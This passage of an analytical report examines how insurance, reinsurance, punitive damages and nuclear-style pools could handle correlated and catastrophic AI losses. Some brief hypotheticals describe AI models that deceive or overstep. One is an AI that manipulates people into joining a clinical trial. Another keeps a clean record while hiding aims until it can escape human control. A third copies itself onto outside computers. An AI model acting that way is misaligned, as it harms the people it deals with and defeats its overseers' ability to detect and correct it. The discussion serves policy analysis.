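The second pattern is more likely because developers use contracts to cap what they owe their business customers. Mixides (2026), in *Gallagher Re report warns traditional insurance is failing to cover AI-related liabilities*, reports the view of Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that liability increasingly falls on businesses that operate AI systems rather than on those that supply the technology. An insurer can therefore face large losses from a model without having insured its developer.

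### Is dependence on a few models a new obstacle?

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged from public materials whether insurers covered the threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear or took no public position. They settled disagreements by discussion.

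Leung and colleagues found no position or too little evidence in 969 combinations. Of the other 461, they classified 243 as covered, 127 as unclear and 91 as excluded. They acknowledge that 243 is an upper bound, because they counted a threat as covered if an insurer named it in its marketing, without checking the contract.

None of the products publicly covers the combined losses when one model fails many customers. Leung and colleagues explain this with six criteria for insurability, condensed from Berliner's list. Losses from dependence on a few models fail three of them: they aren't independent, their maximum size has no clear bound, and customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover them. Leung and colleagues consider this the only new obstacle to insurability they found. They treat false claims about a company's AI as an old problem, because insurers have long refused to cover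 deliberate deception.

The study is convincing that correlated losses are an obstacle to insurance, but less convincing about which losses are correlated. It rates hallucination, in which a model invents facts, as insurable partly because such losses are independent. Yet one of its examples of a shared failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate on certain kinds of prompt. Hallucinations are independent if they are random errors but not if they come from a fault in the model, and an underwriter may be unable to tell which kind to expect.

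An earlier paper, *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023), similarly judged that losses from AI medical diagnosis met the independence criterion. That is reasonable if every hospital has its own system, but if hundreds of hospitals use one model that misses a certain kind of tumour, their losses are strongly correlated.

The obstacle is also less new than Leung and colleagues suggest. They argue that hurricanes have an outside cause and a measurable strength, while a model failure has neither. But cyber insurers have modelled failures of the large cloud companies for years, even though those failures also have no equivalent of wind speed.

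### CyberCube's scenarios

In a report by Laux and colleagues, CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, divides possible AI losses into six families. The first five are legal trouble over how a company built or used AI, bad information, bad automated decisions, physical accidents, and attacks that use or exploit AI. The sixth is failure in the AI supply chain, such as an outage or a withdrawn or compromised model, which could affect every user of a model at the same time.

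CyberCube sees this last family as largely an extension of cyber risk, while Leung and colleagues consider it a new problem. Both can be right, because cyber insurers already know how to cover an outage, but a model that keeps running and gives bad advice could lead to claims under many other kinds of policy.

Laux and colleagues also describe a serious gap in the data. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but it can't easily show what for. An insurer might count 200 companies that use one model without knowing whether they use it to draft emails or approve loans. Questionnaires can partly fill the gap, but the answers go out of date quickly.

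CyberCube has an interest in persuading insurers that they need better models of AI risk. Its six families are still a useful checklist, but the report doesn't estimate how often such events will happen or what they will cost. To calculate a figure like the $2.3 billion above, an insurer would need to know how likely a model is to fail, how many of its customers use it for something important, and how many of those would have a claim. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks even the share of AI agents that depend on the same three developers.

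### What limits, reinsurance and exclusions do

Insurers can protect themselves in several ways without these numbers. A *sublimit* is a lower cap within a policy on one kind of loss. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only up to 2.5% of the policy's limit. An *aggregate limit* caps the total the insurer pays on one customer's claims during the policy. Zhu recommends a separate aggregate limit for AI, so that AI losses don't use up the cover a business needs for cyberattacks.

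The table applies each tool to the year in which the shared model fails and causes 231 losses of $10 million each.

| Protection | What the insurer pays | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.31 billion | Nobody |
| Sublimit of $1 million for AI losses | $231 million | Customers and victims |
| Aggregate limit of $10 million per customer | $2.31 billion | Nobody, since each customer has only one loss |
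| Reinsurer takes a 50% quota share | $1.16 billion | The reinsurer |
| Reinsurer pays up to $2 billion above the first $200 million | $310 million | The reinsurer |
| Exclusion for failures of the shared model | About $80 million | Customers and victims |

The model causes the same $2.31 billion of harm in every row. These tools keep the insurer solvent so that it can pay valid claims, but they don't make the model safer.

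Reinsurance may also just shift the correlated risk to the reinsurer. If the reinsurer in the fifth row sells the same cover to ten insurers whose customers all use this model, it owes $20 billion when the model fails.

Limits can be hard to apply when one fault causes many small losses. Suppose a chatbot gives 400 patients the same wrong dose, each patient's claim is $80,000, and the pharmacy's policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit for each claim. If these are 400 separate claims, the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one claim for $32 million, it pays $5 million. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the two plane strikes counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to state in the contract when multiple AI losses count as one.

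Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes those that could be widespread, according to Tom's Hardware. Trout and colleagues likewise recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now, though it may be hard to prove that the model was at fault.

### Would an insurer press the developer?

An insurer that covers many customers of one model could have more reason to improve it than any single customer. Car insurers similarly gain more from Lojack, a tracker for stolen cars, than any one owner does. LawAI published the same argument for fire-resistant houses, which also protect neighbouring houses. Car insurers' research institute has pushed manufacturers to fit automatic emergency braking.

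In the example, the model's failure costs the unprotected insurer about $22 million a year on average, which would pay for a lot of testing. The insurer can test a public model, report faults and publish the results without a contract with the developer.

But the insurer has little power if the developer ignores it. When an insurer pays a claim, it can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. It gets no better rights than the customer had, so the developer's cap on liability still applies. If each of the 231 customers had paid the developer $60,000 over the previous year, and each contract capped liability at that amount, their insurer could recover at most $14 million of its $2.31 billion loss. It might recover much more where the developer has promised an uncapped indemnity, which Sellers reports Anthropic has done in some contracts.

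An insurer could refuse to cover anyone who uses a particular model. Because there are so few leading developers, it would lose many customers to rival insurers, and the refusal would barely affect the developer unless most other insurers did the same. A joint refusal could raise competition-law problems. Insurers may also be reluctant to confront a developer if they want it to share data about how customers use its models.

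Insurers also have a reason to leave the work to each other, as developers do with safety research. Suppose ten insurers each have 1,000 customers like these, and a testing programme costing $30 million a year would prevent the failure. Together they would save about $224 million a year, but an insurer that paid for the whole programme itself would lose about $8 million. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to set up or support a joint research body.

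The insurer also becomes less interested in the model as it limits its own losses. With the $1 million sublimit, preventing the failure saves it only about $2 million a year, and with the exclusion it saves nothing. The reinsurer that covers all ten insurers would have the strongest reason to press the developer, since it expects to lose an average of $200 million a year. But Trout and colleagues advise reinsurers to make insurers exclude some of these correlated losses, which would remove much of the reinsurer's reason too. They regard such exclusions as temporary, until insurers can model the risk well enough to cover it.

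## Catastrophes larger than any insurer can pay for

Some AI disasters would cost more than all insurers could pay, even if insurers learned to estimate the risk of a shared AI model failing and stopped excluding it from coverage. An insurer can lose no more than it has, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times its capital or a thousand times.

### How much money insurers have

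Insurers have capital of their own, but they pass many of their largest risks to reinsurers, so reinsurers' capital is a rough guide to what the industry can bear. Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance market report results for half year 2026* (2026) puts this capital at a record $688 billion. That includes $147 billion of alternative capital, which comes from outside investors through instruments such as catastrophe bonds. The broker Aon estimates the total at $800 billion (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). The two firms' figures for alternative capital are close, so the gap must come from how much traditional capital they count.

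The industry can't spend all its capital on one AI disaster, because that capital also backs its promises to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and much else. ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* puts the ten-year average cost of natural catastrophes at $136 billion a year.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They place the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which caused American losses in the tens of billions, below this threshold, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the COVID-19 pandemic above it. The table compares the industry's money with the costs of past events and one published AI scenario.

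| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Highest limit on a specialist AI policy |
| $300 million | Most cover that OpenAI has reportedly arranged for emerging AI risks |
| $40 billion | Losses from the 2025 California wildfires |
| $50 billion | Rough ceiling on private cover for one AI catastrophe |
| $100 billion | Direct damage in the AI scenario |
| $150 billion | American losses from the 2001 attacks, in 2026 dollars |
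| $688 billion | Reinsurers' capital, by the lower estimate |
| Several trillion dollars | Lost American output in the AI scenario |
| $20 trillion | American losses from COVID-19, in 2026 dollars |

The wildfire figure comes from S&P Global's *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*. These amounts don't all measure the same thing. Much of the pandemic's cost, for example, was harm to people's health that no insurer had promised to pay for.

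An AI disaster could also shrink insurers' capital just when they needed it. According to Trout and colleagues, leading AI-related companies account for roughly three-quarters of the returns since ChatGPT's launch on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. If a disaster made investors sell their shares in these companies, even insurers that had never covered AI would lose money on their investments. A 10% fall in reinsurers' capital would be a loss of about $69 billion, which is more than the coverage private insurers are likely to offer for any one AI catastrophe.

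### Where the AI scenario figures come from

In the AI scenario, about $100 billion of direct damage costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Trout and colleagues based this figure on scenarios for cyber catastrophes, not on a simulation of an AI failure. The cyber scenarios estimate how far an economy's total output would fall short of its forecast over five years. The researchers assumed that an AI disaster could spread through the economy in a similar way, as insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors sold shares.

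They cite the 2001 attacks as a precedent for such a slowdown. Insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies, and many borrowers could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans. Airlines stopped flying and major construction projects halted until the government intervened.

But the multiplier for the 2001 attacks was much smaller. Deaths and destroyed property accounted for about $56 billion of the $150 billion loss, so the total was less than three times the direct damage. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would mean a total loss of about $270 billion. A loss of several trillion dollars is possible if businesses depend heavily on AI by then, but that estimate is based on the comparison with cyberattacks.

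PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance. Many of the people who wrote the report do have a commercial interest in this market.

AIUC also calculated what the United States could lose without any disaster, if poor insurance slowed the adoption of AI. It started with an estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that AI will raise American output by 5.4% over ten years, or about $1.97 trillion. The IMF's estimate depends partly on a score for how prepared a country is, which is 0.77 for the United States. AIUC lowered the score to 0.71 in a bad scenario and raised it to 0.79 in a good one:

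$1.97 trillion × (0.79 − 0.71) ÷ 0.77 ≈ $205 billion

AIUC chose both scores itself, so the result shows how much would be at stake if insurance mattered that much, but isn't evidence that it does.

### Why an insurer's incentive stops at its limit

Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a precaution would cut that chance to 0.05%. The precaution reduces expected harm by $500 million a year, but it reduces the expected payout of an insurer with a $1 billion limit by only $500,000 a year.

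| Insurer's limit | What the precaution saves the insurer each year |
|---|---|
| $50 million | $25,000 |
| $300 million | $150,000 |
| $1 billion | $500,000 |
| $50 billion | $25 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million |

If the precaution cost $20 million a year, it would be an excellent investment for society. But the insurer would lose money by paying for it unless its coverage limit was above $40 billion, which is close to the most that private insurers are likely to offer.

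The premium would also give the developer little reason to take the precaution. The catastrophe adds $1 million a year to the expected claims under the $1 billion policy, and the precaution cuts this to $500,000. Even an insurer that understood the risk perfectly and priced it fairly could offer a discount of only about $500,000 for a $20 million precaution.

A rich developer has more at stake than its insurer. If a catastrophe would make Anthropic's $1.75 trillion of shares worthless, a precaution that cut its annual probability by 0.05 percentage points would be worth $875 million a year to shareholders. Insurance with a $1 billion limit barely weakens or strengthens the developer's incentive to take such precautions. If the developer underestimates the danger or ignores it in a race with rivals, the insurer has too little at stake to make up for the mistake.

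An insurer has no financial incentive to reduce the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. It could promise any sum, collect premiums for years and never pay. Trout and colleagues accept that nobody can insure against extinction, but they argue that covering risks correlated with it may help to control it. Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a disaster short of extinction could also leave no working courts to hear victims' claims.

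### Would the same safeguards prevent smaller losses?

An insurer may require a precaution against a catastrophe because the precaution also prevents ordinary claims. Suppose the insurer with the $1 billion limit expects to pay $60 million a year on smaller losses, and the $20 million precaution would halve those too. The insurer would then save $30.5 million a year, so it has good reason to insist on the precaution. Only $500,000 of that saving comes from lower expected payouts for the catastrophe.

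This is the best reply to the objection, and it probably holds for some AI risks. An agent carelessly given access to a company's systems might delete one database this year and disrupt a payment network later. Strict limits on access would help prevent both.

Trout and colleagues also find signs that the worst AI losses are growing in steps. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, seeking at least $110 million according to PYMNTS. An insurer that paid such claims would have a reason to demand better safeguards before larger losses occur.

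But these losses come from false information, and an insurer can infer little from them about whether a model could help terrorists build a biological weapon. A model might refuse every such request, or fail to give useful help, until a new version gave one group the help it needed. The insurer would have no earlier claims to learn from and no smaller losses to prevent.

AI models can gain new abilities suddenly. With the help of Anthropic's Mythos, Mozilla released 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Mozilla used the model for defence, but an attacker with the same ability could have found many of the same flaws. An insurer could not have predicted this jump in ability from 2025 claims.

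A model with hidden aims might deliberately avoid small accidents. Weil describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Its safety record would look excellent, so an insurer that based premiums on past claims would charge the developer less.

Even when small accidents are common, the safeguards that prevent them may do nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the developer can afford only one of two $20 million projects. A filter for wrong answers would halve the smaller claims, while a system that detects sabotage by the model would halve the chance of the $1 trillion loss. The filter would save the insurer $30 million a year, and the detection system would save it $500,000. The insurer would demand the filter, although the detection system would prevent far more harm.

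The smaller accidents also have to cost the insurer money. Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police may have been a useful warning, but it led to no claim. Trout and colleagues add that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse of AI, as they have with cyberattacks. If an insurer excludes such misuse, it gains nothing by preventing small cases.

### What a large first layer can pay for

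An insurer might cover only the first layer of losses from a catastrophe, say $1 billion, and leave the rest to others. Supporters of this arrangement hope that the first layer would be large enough to make serious modelling and inspection worth paying for, and that this work would also reveal dangers that could cause larger losses.

Premiums could pay for technical checks on developers. At the upper end of Trout's estimate, a $1 billion policy would cost $100 million a year, if the same rate applied to a limit this large. A fifth of that would pay for 40 engineers at $500,000 each, about as many people as work at the evaluator METR. While looking for problems that could lead to a $1 billion claim, these engineers might well find problems that could lead to a catastrophe.

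An insurer with a $1 billion limit will study what could cause a loss of $1 billion, but it gains nothing by studying how much worse the loss could get. Suppose a model starts copying itself onto outside computers, and an emergency shutdown plan would hold the damage to $2 billion instead of $2 trillion. The insurer pays $1 billion either way, so the plan saves it nothing. Someone else would have to pay for measures that contain a disaster after it has begun.

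The first layer also has to include catastrophes. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to start excluding AI catastrophes that their ordinary policies cover without mentioning, and to help develop proper coverage for them. If insurers only exclude these catastrophes, their inspectors will have no financial reason to look for catastrophic risks.

Catastrophe bonds could raise more money. Investors put money in a trust and receive high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues note that these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. The bonds' prices might reveal what investors know about the danger, as some scholars hope, but developers know far more, so someone would still have to inspect the developers. An investor with $10 million in such a bond is unlikely to pay for an inspection, because the precaution in the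 example would save them only $5,000 a year.

### An insurer that fears its own ruin

An ordinary insurer could pay a $1 billion claim and stay in business. An insurer that covered only AI developers might not survive, and its owners would then lose its future profits as well as its capital. If it had $5 billion of capital and expected future profits worth $10 billion, the precaution would save its owners 0.05% of $15 billion, or $7.5 million a year.

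That is 15 times the incentive of the insurer with the $1 billion limit, but only 1.5% of the benefit to society, and still too little to justify a $20 million precaution. A $5 billion loss would ruin this insurer as surely as a $1 trillion loss, so it too has no financial reason to care how far a loss exceeds $5 billion.

The fear of ruin may be weaker in practice. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, an insurer has a 98% chance of getting through 20 years without one, so its managers could earn bonuses for their whole careers while ignoring the risk. Its owners may not worry much either if they hold shares in many other companies or expect the government to rescue the insurer.

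The insurer's staff have a personal reason to be careful, since a catastrophe could kill them too. But the developer's staff have the same reason, so it isn't a special advantage of insurance.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Under Weil's proposal for punitive damages, a company would pay for the risk of a catastrophe when one of its AI systems has a near miss.

In Weil's example, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The victims might be owed $20 million. But the case shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goals, and a more capable system with the same fault might cause a disaster.

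Weil offers this as an alternative to Anthropic's position in a letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047. Anthropic wanted the law to hold companies responsible for catastrophes that had occurred rather than enforce rules beforehand. Weil agrees with the emphasis on liability but disagrees with waiting for a catastrophe before imposing it.

The essay gives only the outline of a formula. One way to calculate the award is to divide the harm from a catastrophe by the number of successful near-miss lawsuits for every catastrophe:

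punitive award = harm from a catastrophe ÷ near-miss lawsuits per catastrophe

The table applies this to the $1 trillion catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.1%.

| Near-miss lawsuits per catastrophe | How often one happens | Punitive award in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Once a year | $1 billion |
| 100 | Once in ten years | $10 billion |
| 10 | Once in 100 years | $100 billion |

In every row, the developer's expected payment is $1 billion a year, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. But if the developer and its insurance can pay at most $50 billion, they can't pay the full award in the last row, and the expected payment falls below the expected harm. Weil argues more generally that with 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum that insurance could cover, but that with ten warnings they probably can't deter the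 most extreme risks.

The proposal could also strengthen the insurer's incentive to reduce the danger. Suppose near misses happen once a year and the law allows the insurer with the $1 billion limit to pay punitive damages. If the precaution halves the danger and courts halve the award to match, the precaution saves the insurer $500 million a year instead of $500,000. Where state law forbids insurers from paying punitive damages, only the developer would have this incentive.

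Trout and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether the law should limit or expand punitive damages. Limiting or banning them would make developers easier to insure, because insurers could better predict what they might owe. Weil would expand them, because developers now ignore the danger they create. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends expanding punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and requiring insurance for some uses of AI.

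### Problems of proof and estimation

The victims must first win their case, which under negligence law means showing that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks courts would rarely ask whether it was reasonable to build or release the model at all, just as they don't ask whether a driver who hits someone needed such a large car. He therefore wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to using dynamite or keeping tigers.

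The award may also be unconstitutional in the United States. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. A $1 billion award on top of $20 million of compensation would be 50 times the compensation. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, a group that includes almost everyone at risk in a near miss.

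Courts would then have to estimate a danger that experts can't agree on. If a court values each life at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $80 billion a year. If the true chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is $8 billion a year. Nobody can measure such small chances, so the size of the award would depend largely on which expert the court believed. Weil acknowledges this problem and asks AI safety researchers to develop better methods.

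A crude estimate could also reward the wrong precautions. If courts charged $1 billion for every near miss, however dangerous the model was, a developer would save nothing by halving the chance of catastrophe unless the number of near misses also fell. It could, however, save $1 billion a year by training the model to avoid embarrassing mistakes, even if catastrophe remained just as likely.

Developers could also settle early. A victim with a $20 million injury would probably accept $100 million to drop the case before a court estimated the danger to everyone else. The developer would pay a tenth of the intended award. The law could prevent this by letting a public official pursue the punitive part of the claim, but then the proposal would depend on the government's judgement of the risk.

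Liability is also hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the harm occurs. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

### Where another authority has to take over

An insurer could push developers to prevent losses up to its coverage limit. It could also make much larger catastrophes less likely if they have the same causes as smaller accidents that it covers and expects to pay for often. The punitive damages Weil proposes might extend this effect to catastrophes that are preceded by many near misses, provided that courts can estimate the danger and developers can afford to pay.

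If a catastrophe could happen without such warnings, somebody has to be able to stop a release before any harm occurs. Weil says that if warnings turn out to be unlikely, lawmakers may need to consider requiring approval for AI models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. A government also has information that private insurers lack. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

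A regulator would also have to require emergency shutdown plans and other measures that mainly reduce losses beyond what any insurer would cover. It would share some of an insurer's difficulties, including relying on developers for much of its evidence, but it could act on a danger that would never produce a claim.

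## Nuclear pools, mutuals, mandates and state backstops as models for AI

The United States has a system for nuclear accidents that could cost more than any insurer can pay. Reactor owners must buy insurance, they share larger losses among themselves, and Congress decides how to handle losses beyond that. Several proposals for AI borrow from this system.

### Who pays after a reactor accident

In the early days of nuclear power, utilities largely refused to build plants because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits reactor owners' liability to the public and specifies how claims are funded. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current layers of funding.

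| Layer | Who pays | Most it pays for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers of the plant | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, at up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, at up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No set amount |

The industry therefore owes at most about $16.3 billion for one accident. Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens, and then no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years, which protects the owners but could leave victims waiting.

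After a severe release of radiation, nuclear plant owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The owners also take on all liability to the public, and ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Insurers can therefore put all the cover they are willing to sell in one place, without worrying that a supplier's policy will add to the same loss.

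The system worked well after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, reports in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer.

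No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly it would work. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Critics call this limit a subsidy because it spares owners part of the cost of the worst accidents.

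### The pool, the mutual and the institute

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies that share the risk, sells all the liability cover in the first layer. Trout reports that ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants that its inspectors rate poorly.

A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual owned by the power companies. It pays the owner's costs of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. The NRC has required at least $1.06 billion of this cover per site since Three Mile Island, and NEIL is the only company that provides it.

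NEIL's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry inspects its own plants and shares good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how INPO responded when one power company ignored its warnings. INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

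ANI's surcharges are probably a much weaker threat than the loss of its coverage. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so even doubling it would hardly matter to the plant's owner. But the owner cannot legally run the plant without insurance, so ANI's power comes largely from the government.

### Did insurers know the risk better than the government?

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare catastrophes comes from the early years of nuclear insurance. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, insurers estimated the frequency of serious incidents at roughly 1 in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). This proved much closer than the estimate in the latest government report, which was 1 in 20,000.

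The appendix to Trout's longer article shows that this evidence is less direct than it sounds. Chernick and colleagues inferred the figure of 1 in 400 from the premiums that insurers charged, in a 1981 study of how to pay for dismantling old plants. A 1992 study used records of actual accidents to show that this figure was more accurate than the government's, which came from the Rasmussen Report of 1975. The appendix also calls the gap between the two estimates two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), but it is a factor of 50.

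A premium is a poor guide to how likely an insurer thinks a serious accident is. Part of the premium pays for expenses, profit and the insurer's uncertainty, and many accidents would cost less than the policy's limit. A premium of $250,000 for $100 million of cover would imply a 1 in 400 chance of a serious accident only if the whole premium went towards expected claims and every such accident used up the limit. Chernick and colleagues may have allowed for all this, but they would have had to guess at some of it.

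The same crude calculation for 2025, with a premium of $1.1 million and a limit of $500 million, gives a probability of 1 in 455. Trout says serious incidents have become more than ten times rarer over the years, yet insurers' apparent estimate of the risk has barely changed. This suggests that the premium depends at least as much on what insurers want to be paid for taking on an uncertain risk as on how likely they think an accident is.

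The insurers' caution was still valuable. An insurer that believed the government's estimate would have thought $5,000 a year enough to cover expected claims on that $100 million policy, and would have learned from Three Mile Island how wrong that was. An AI insurer might be just as cautious, but a developer can't tell from a high price alone which safeguard to fix.

### How much credit do the insurers deserve?

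Trout says that American nuclear plants became safer "in no small part thanks to insurers". This claim is hard to verify because several other bodies were also working on plant safety.

The most important is the NRC, which issues licences, writes rules and enforces them (NRC, 2026). It also keeps two resident inspectors at every operating plant, who see far more of the daily work than a visiting insurance engineer can. The timing is another reason not to give ANI most of the credit. The insurers' pool was covering plants well before Three Mile Island, while INPO, the compulsory clean-up cover and much stricter regulation came afterwards.

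ANI's ratings of plants correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that INPO mostly keeps private. This is good evidence that ANI's engineers measure something real. It does not show that they find problems the other inspectors miss, which an extra check must do to be worth having.

In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that would cut the hours its staff spend on direct inspections by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). If plants stay as safe after the cut, that would be some evidence that the insurers, INPO and the operators can do more without the regulator than sceptics think. But serious accidents are so rare that it could take decades to tell.

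### How AI differs from nuclear power

A reactor stays in one place, so an insurer can write a policy for each site and estimate who lives nearby. An AI developer's model has no obvious equivalent of a site. It can run for millions of people at once, and a fault in it is present in every copy.

Reactors also change slowly, so an inspector can study the same design for decades, while an AI developer may replace its main model within months. Running a reactor requires a licence, but American developers don't need one to train or release a model, so an insurer that withdrew its cover could not stop a developer from carrying on.

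Finally, there are few leading AI developers to share a loss. If five developers split a bill equally, each pays 20%, compared with about 1% per reactor when 95 reactors split it, though some companies own several reactors. AI developers are also fierce rivals, whereas most American power companies had regional monopolies when they set up INPO and had little to fear from showing each other their plants.

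### Trout's compulsory catastrophe cover

Trout would give an AI insurer some of the power that licensing gives ANI. A law would require a few leading developers to buy cover of about $2 billion or more for named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Insurers could not exclude these dangers. Developers could not insure themselves through captives, and the insurer would need a strong financial rating.

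Trout contrasts this with a law that requires thousands of businesses to carry perhaps $100 million in coverage for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would spread their attention over many small policies and exclude the worst risks if the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives. Such a law would do little to prevent a catastrophe, though it would look tougher because it applied to more companies.

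Even with a $2 billion policy, the insurer would bear only a small share of the possible harm. In the earlier example, a $20 million precaution halved the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That precaution would reduce this insurer's expected claims by only $1 million a year.

The insurer would have better information, because developers could not avoid its inspectors by going uninsured and it would have only a few developers to study. Trout also suggests requiring the insurer to search systematically for new threats. Insurers have priced catastrophes reasonably well when they knew they were covering them, but badly when they had not considered them.

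But the insurance may not be available. Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. If the law required developers to carry cover that nobody sold, it would amount to a ban. Trout calls this a "pyrrhic victory" and wants the government to prevent it by encouraging developers to form a mutual. If they refused, Trout would have the government force insurers to sell the cover together through a *joint underwriting association*, a pool much like ANI.

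Price is a smaller obstacle for the richest developers. Trout's upper estimate is an annual premium of 10% of the policy limit, so a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic earned about that much every two days in the first half of 2026. But the rate is about 45 times the rate nuclear plants pay, so a large part of the premium would compensate insurers for their uncertainty.

Trout does not fully resolve another problem with a forced pool. If the law obliges insurers to cover every leading developer, they can no longer refuse cover, which is their strongest threat. They could still raise premiums or set conditions, but someone would have to decide what happens when a developer breaks those conditions. A regulator that could suspend a developer's right to release models would solve this, and ANI and INPO are both backed by a regulator with comparable power over nuclear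 plants.

Lawmakers might also treat compulsory insurance as a reason not to build their own expertise. Trout accepts that this danger is real, but argues that private and public regulation can strengthen each other, since companies regulate themselves better when they fear that the government will intervene. INPO's history supports this argument, because its warnings went to the NRC as well as to the company's board.

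### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout's first choice is for a mutual to sell this cover. Each developer would pay premiums based on its risk and the scale of its activities, and the mutual would return any surplus to its members. Trout and colleagues also list a developers' mutual among the tools that may be needed for AI catastrophes, and Dattani has centred a separate proposal on the idea.

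A mutual gives developers a stake in each other's safety. If five equal members cover a $10 billion claim, each pays $2 billion, so each has good reason to want its rivals inspected. The small membership also reduces moral hazard, because the developer that caused the loss pays a fifth of it, compared with 0.2% in a mutual with 500 equal members.

The same arithmetic makes the mutual a poor way to spread losses. A disaster at one developer might also make customers and investors abandon the others, so the members would be short of money just when they had to pay. The mutual would therefore need reinsurance or a large reserve, and its outside backers might be as reluctant as ordinary insurers to take on the risk.

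A mutual would probably have more expertise than any other AI insurer, because developers employ many of the people who understand advanced models. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies lend staff to inspect each other's plants. But an engineer who inspects a rival may later work on a competing model. Developers would have to trust the mutual with trade secrets, and some would try to show it as little as possible.

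One objection is that developers would run the body that inspects them. Trout replies that no single member would control the board. That would stop one developer from exempting itself from a rule, but all five could still agree on a weak one. For example, they might all vote against a new test if it would delay everyone's next release by a month.

Developers might also vote for the delay, because one that would never accept it alone may welcome it if its closest rivals have to wait too. This is the best argument for a mutual, since a mutual can deal with the race between developers in a way that separate insurers cannot. It works less well if an important competitor stays outside, for instance by being in another country.

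The power companies cooperated after an accident had frightened the public and put the whole industry at risk. AI developers have not had an accident of that kind, so they may commit little to a voluntary mutual until it is too late to prevent one. Independent directors would help, and a duty to report serious findings to a regulator would make it harder for members to hide them.

Competition law is another difficulty, because rivals would be agreeing on safety rules and prices. Trout points out that the US McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from claims that they organised a boycott. The mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. To expel one for poor safety, it would need clear written standards and evidence that the developer had broken them.

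### Shipowners' clubs

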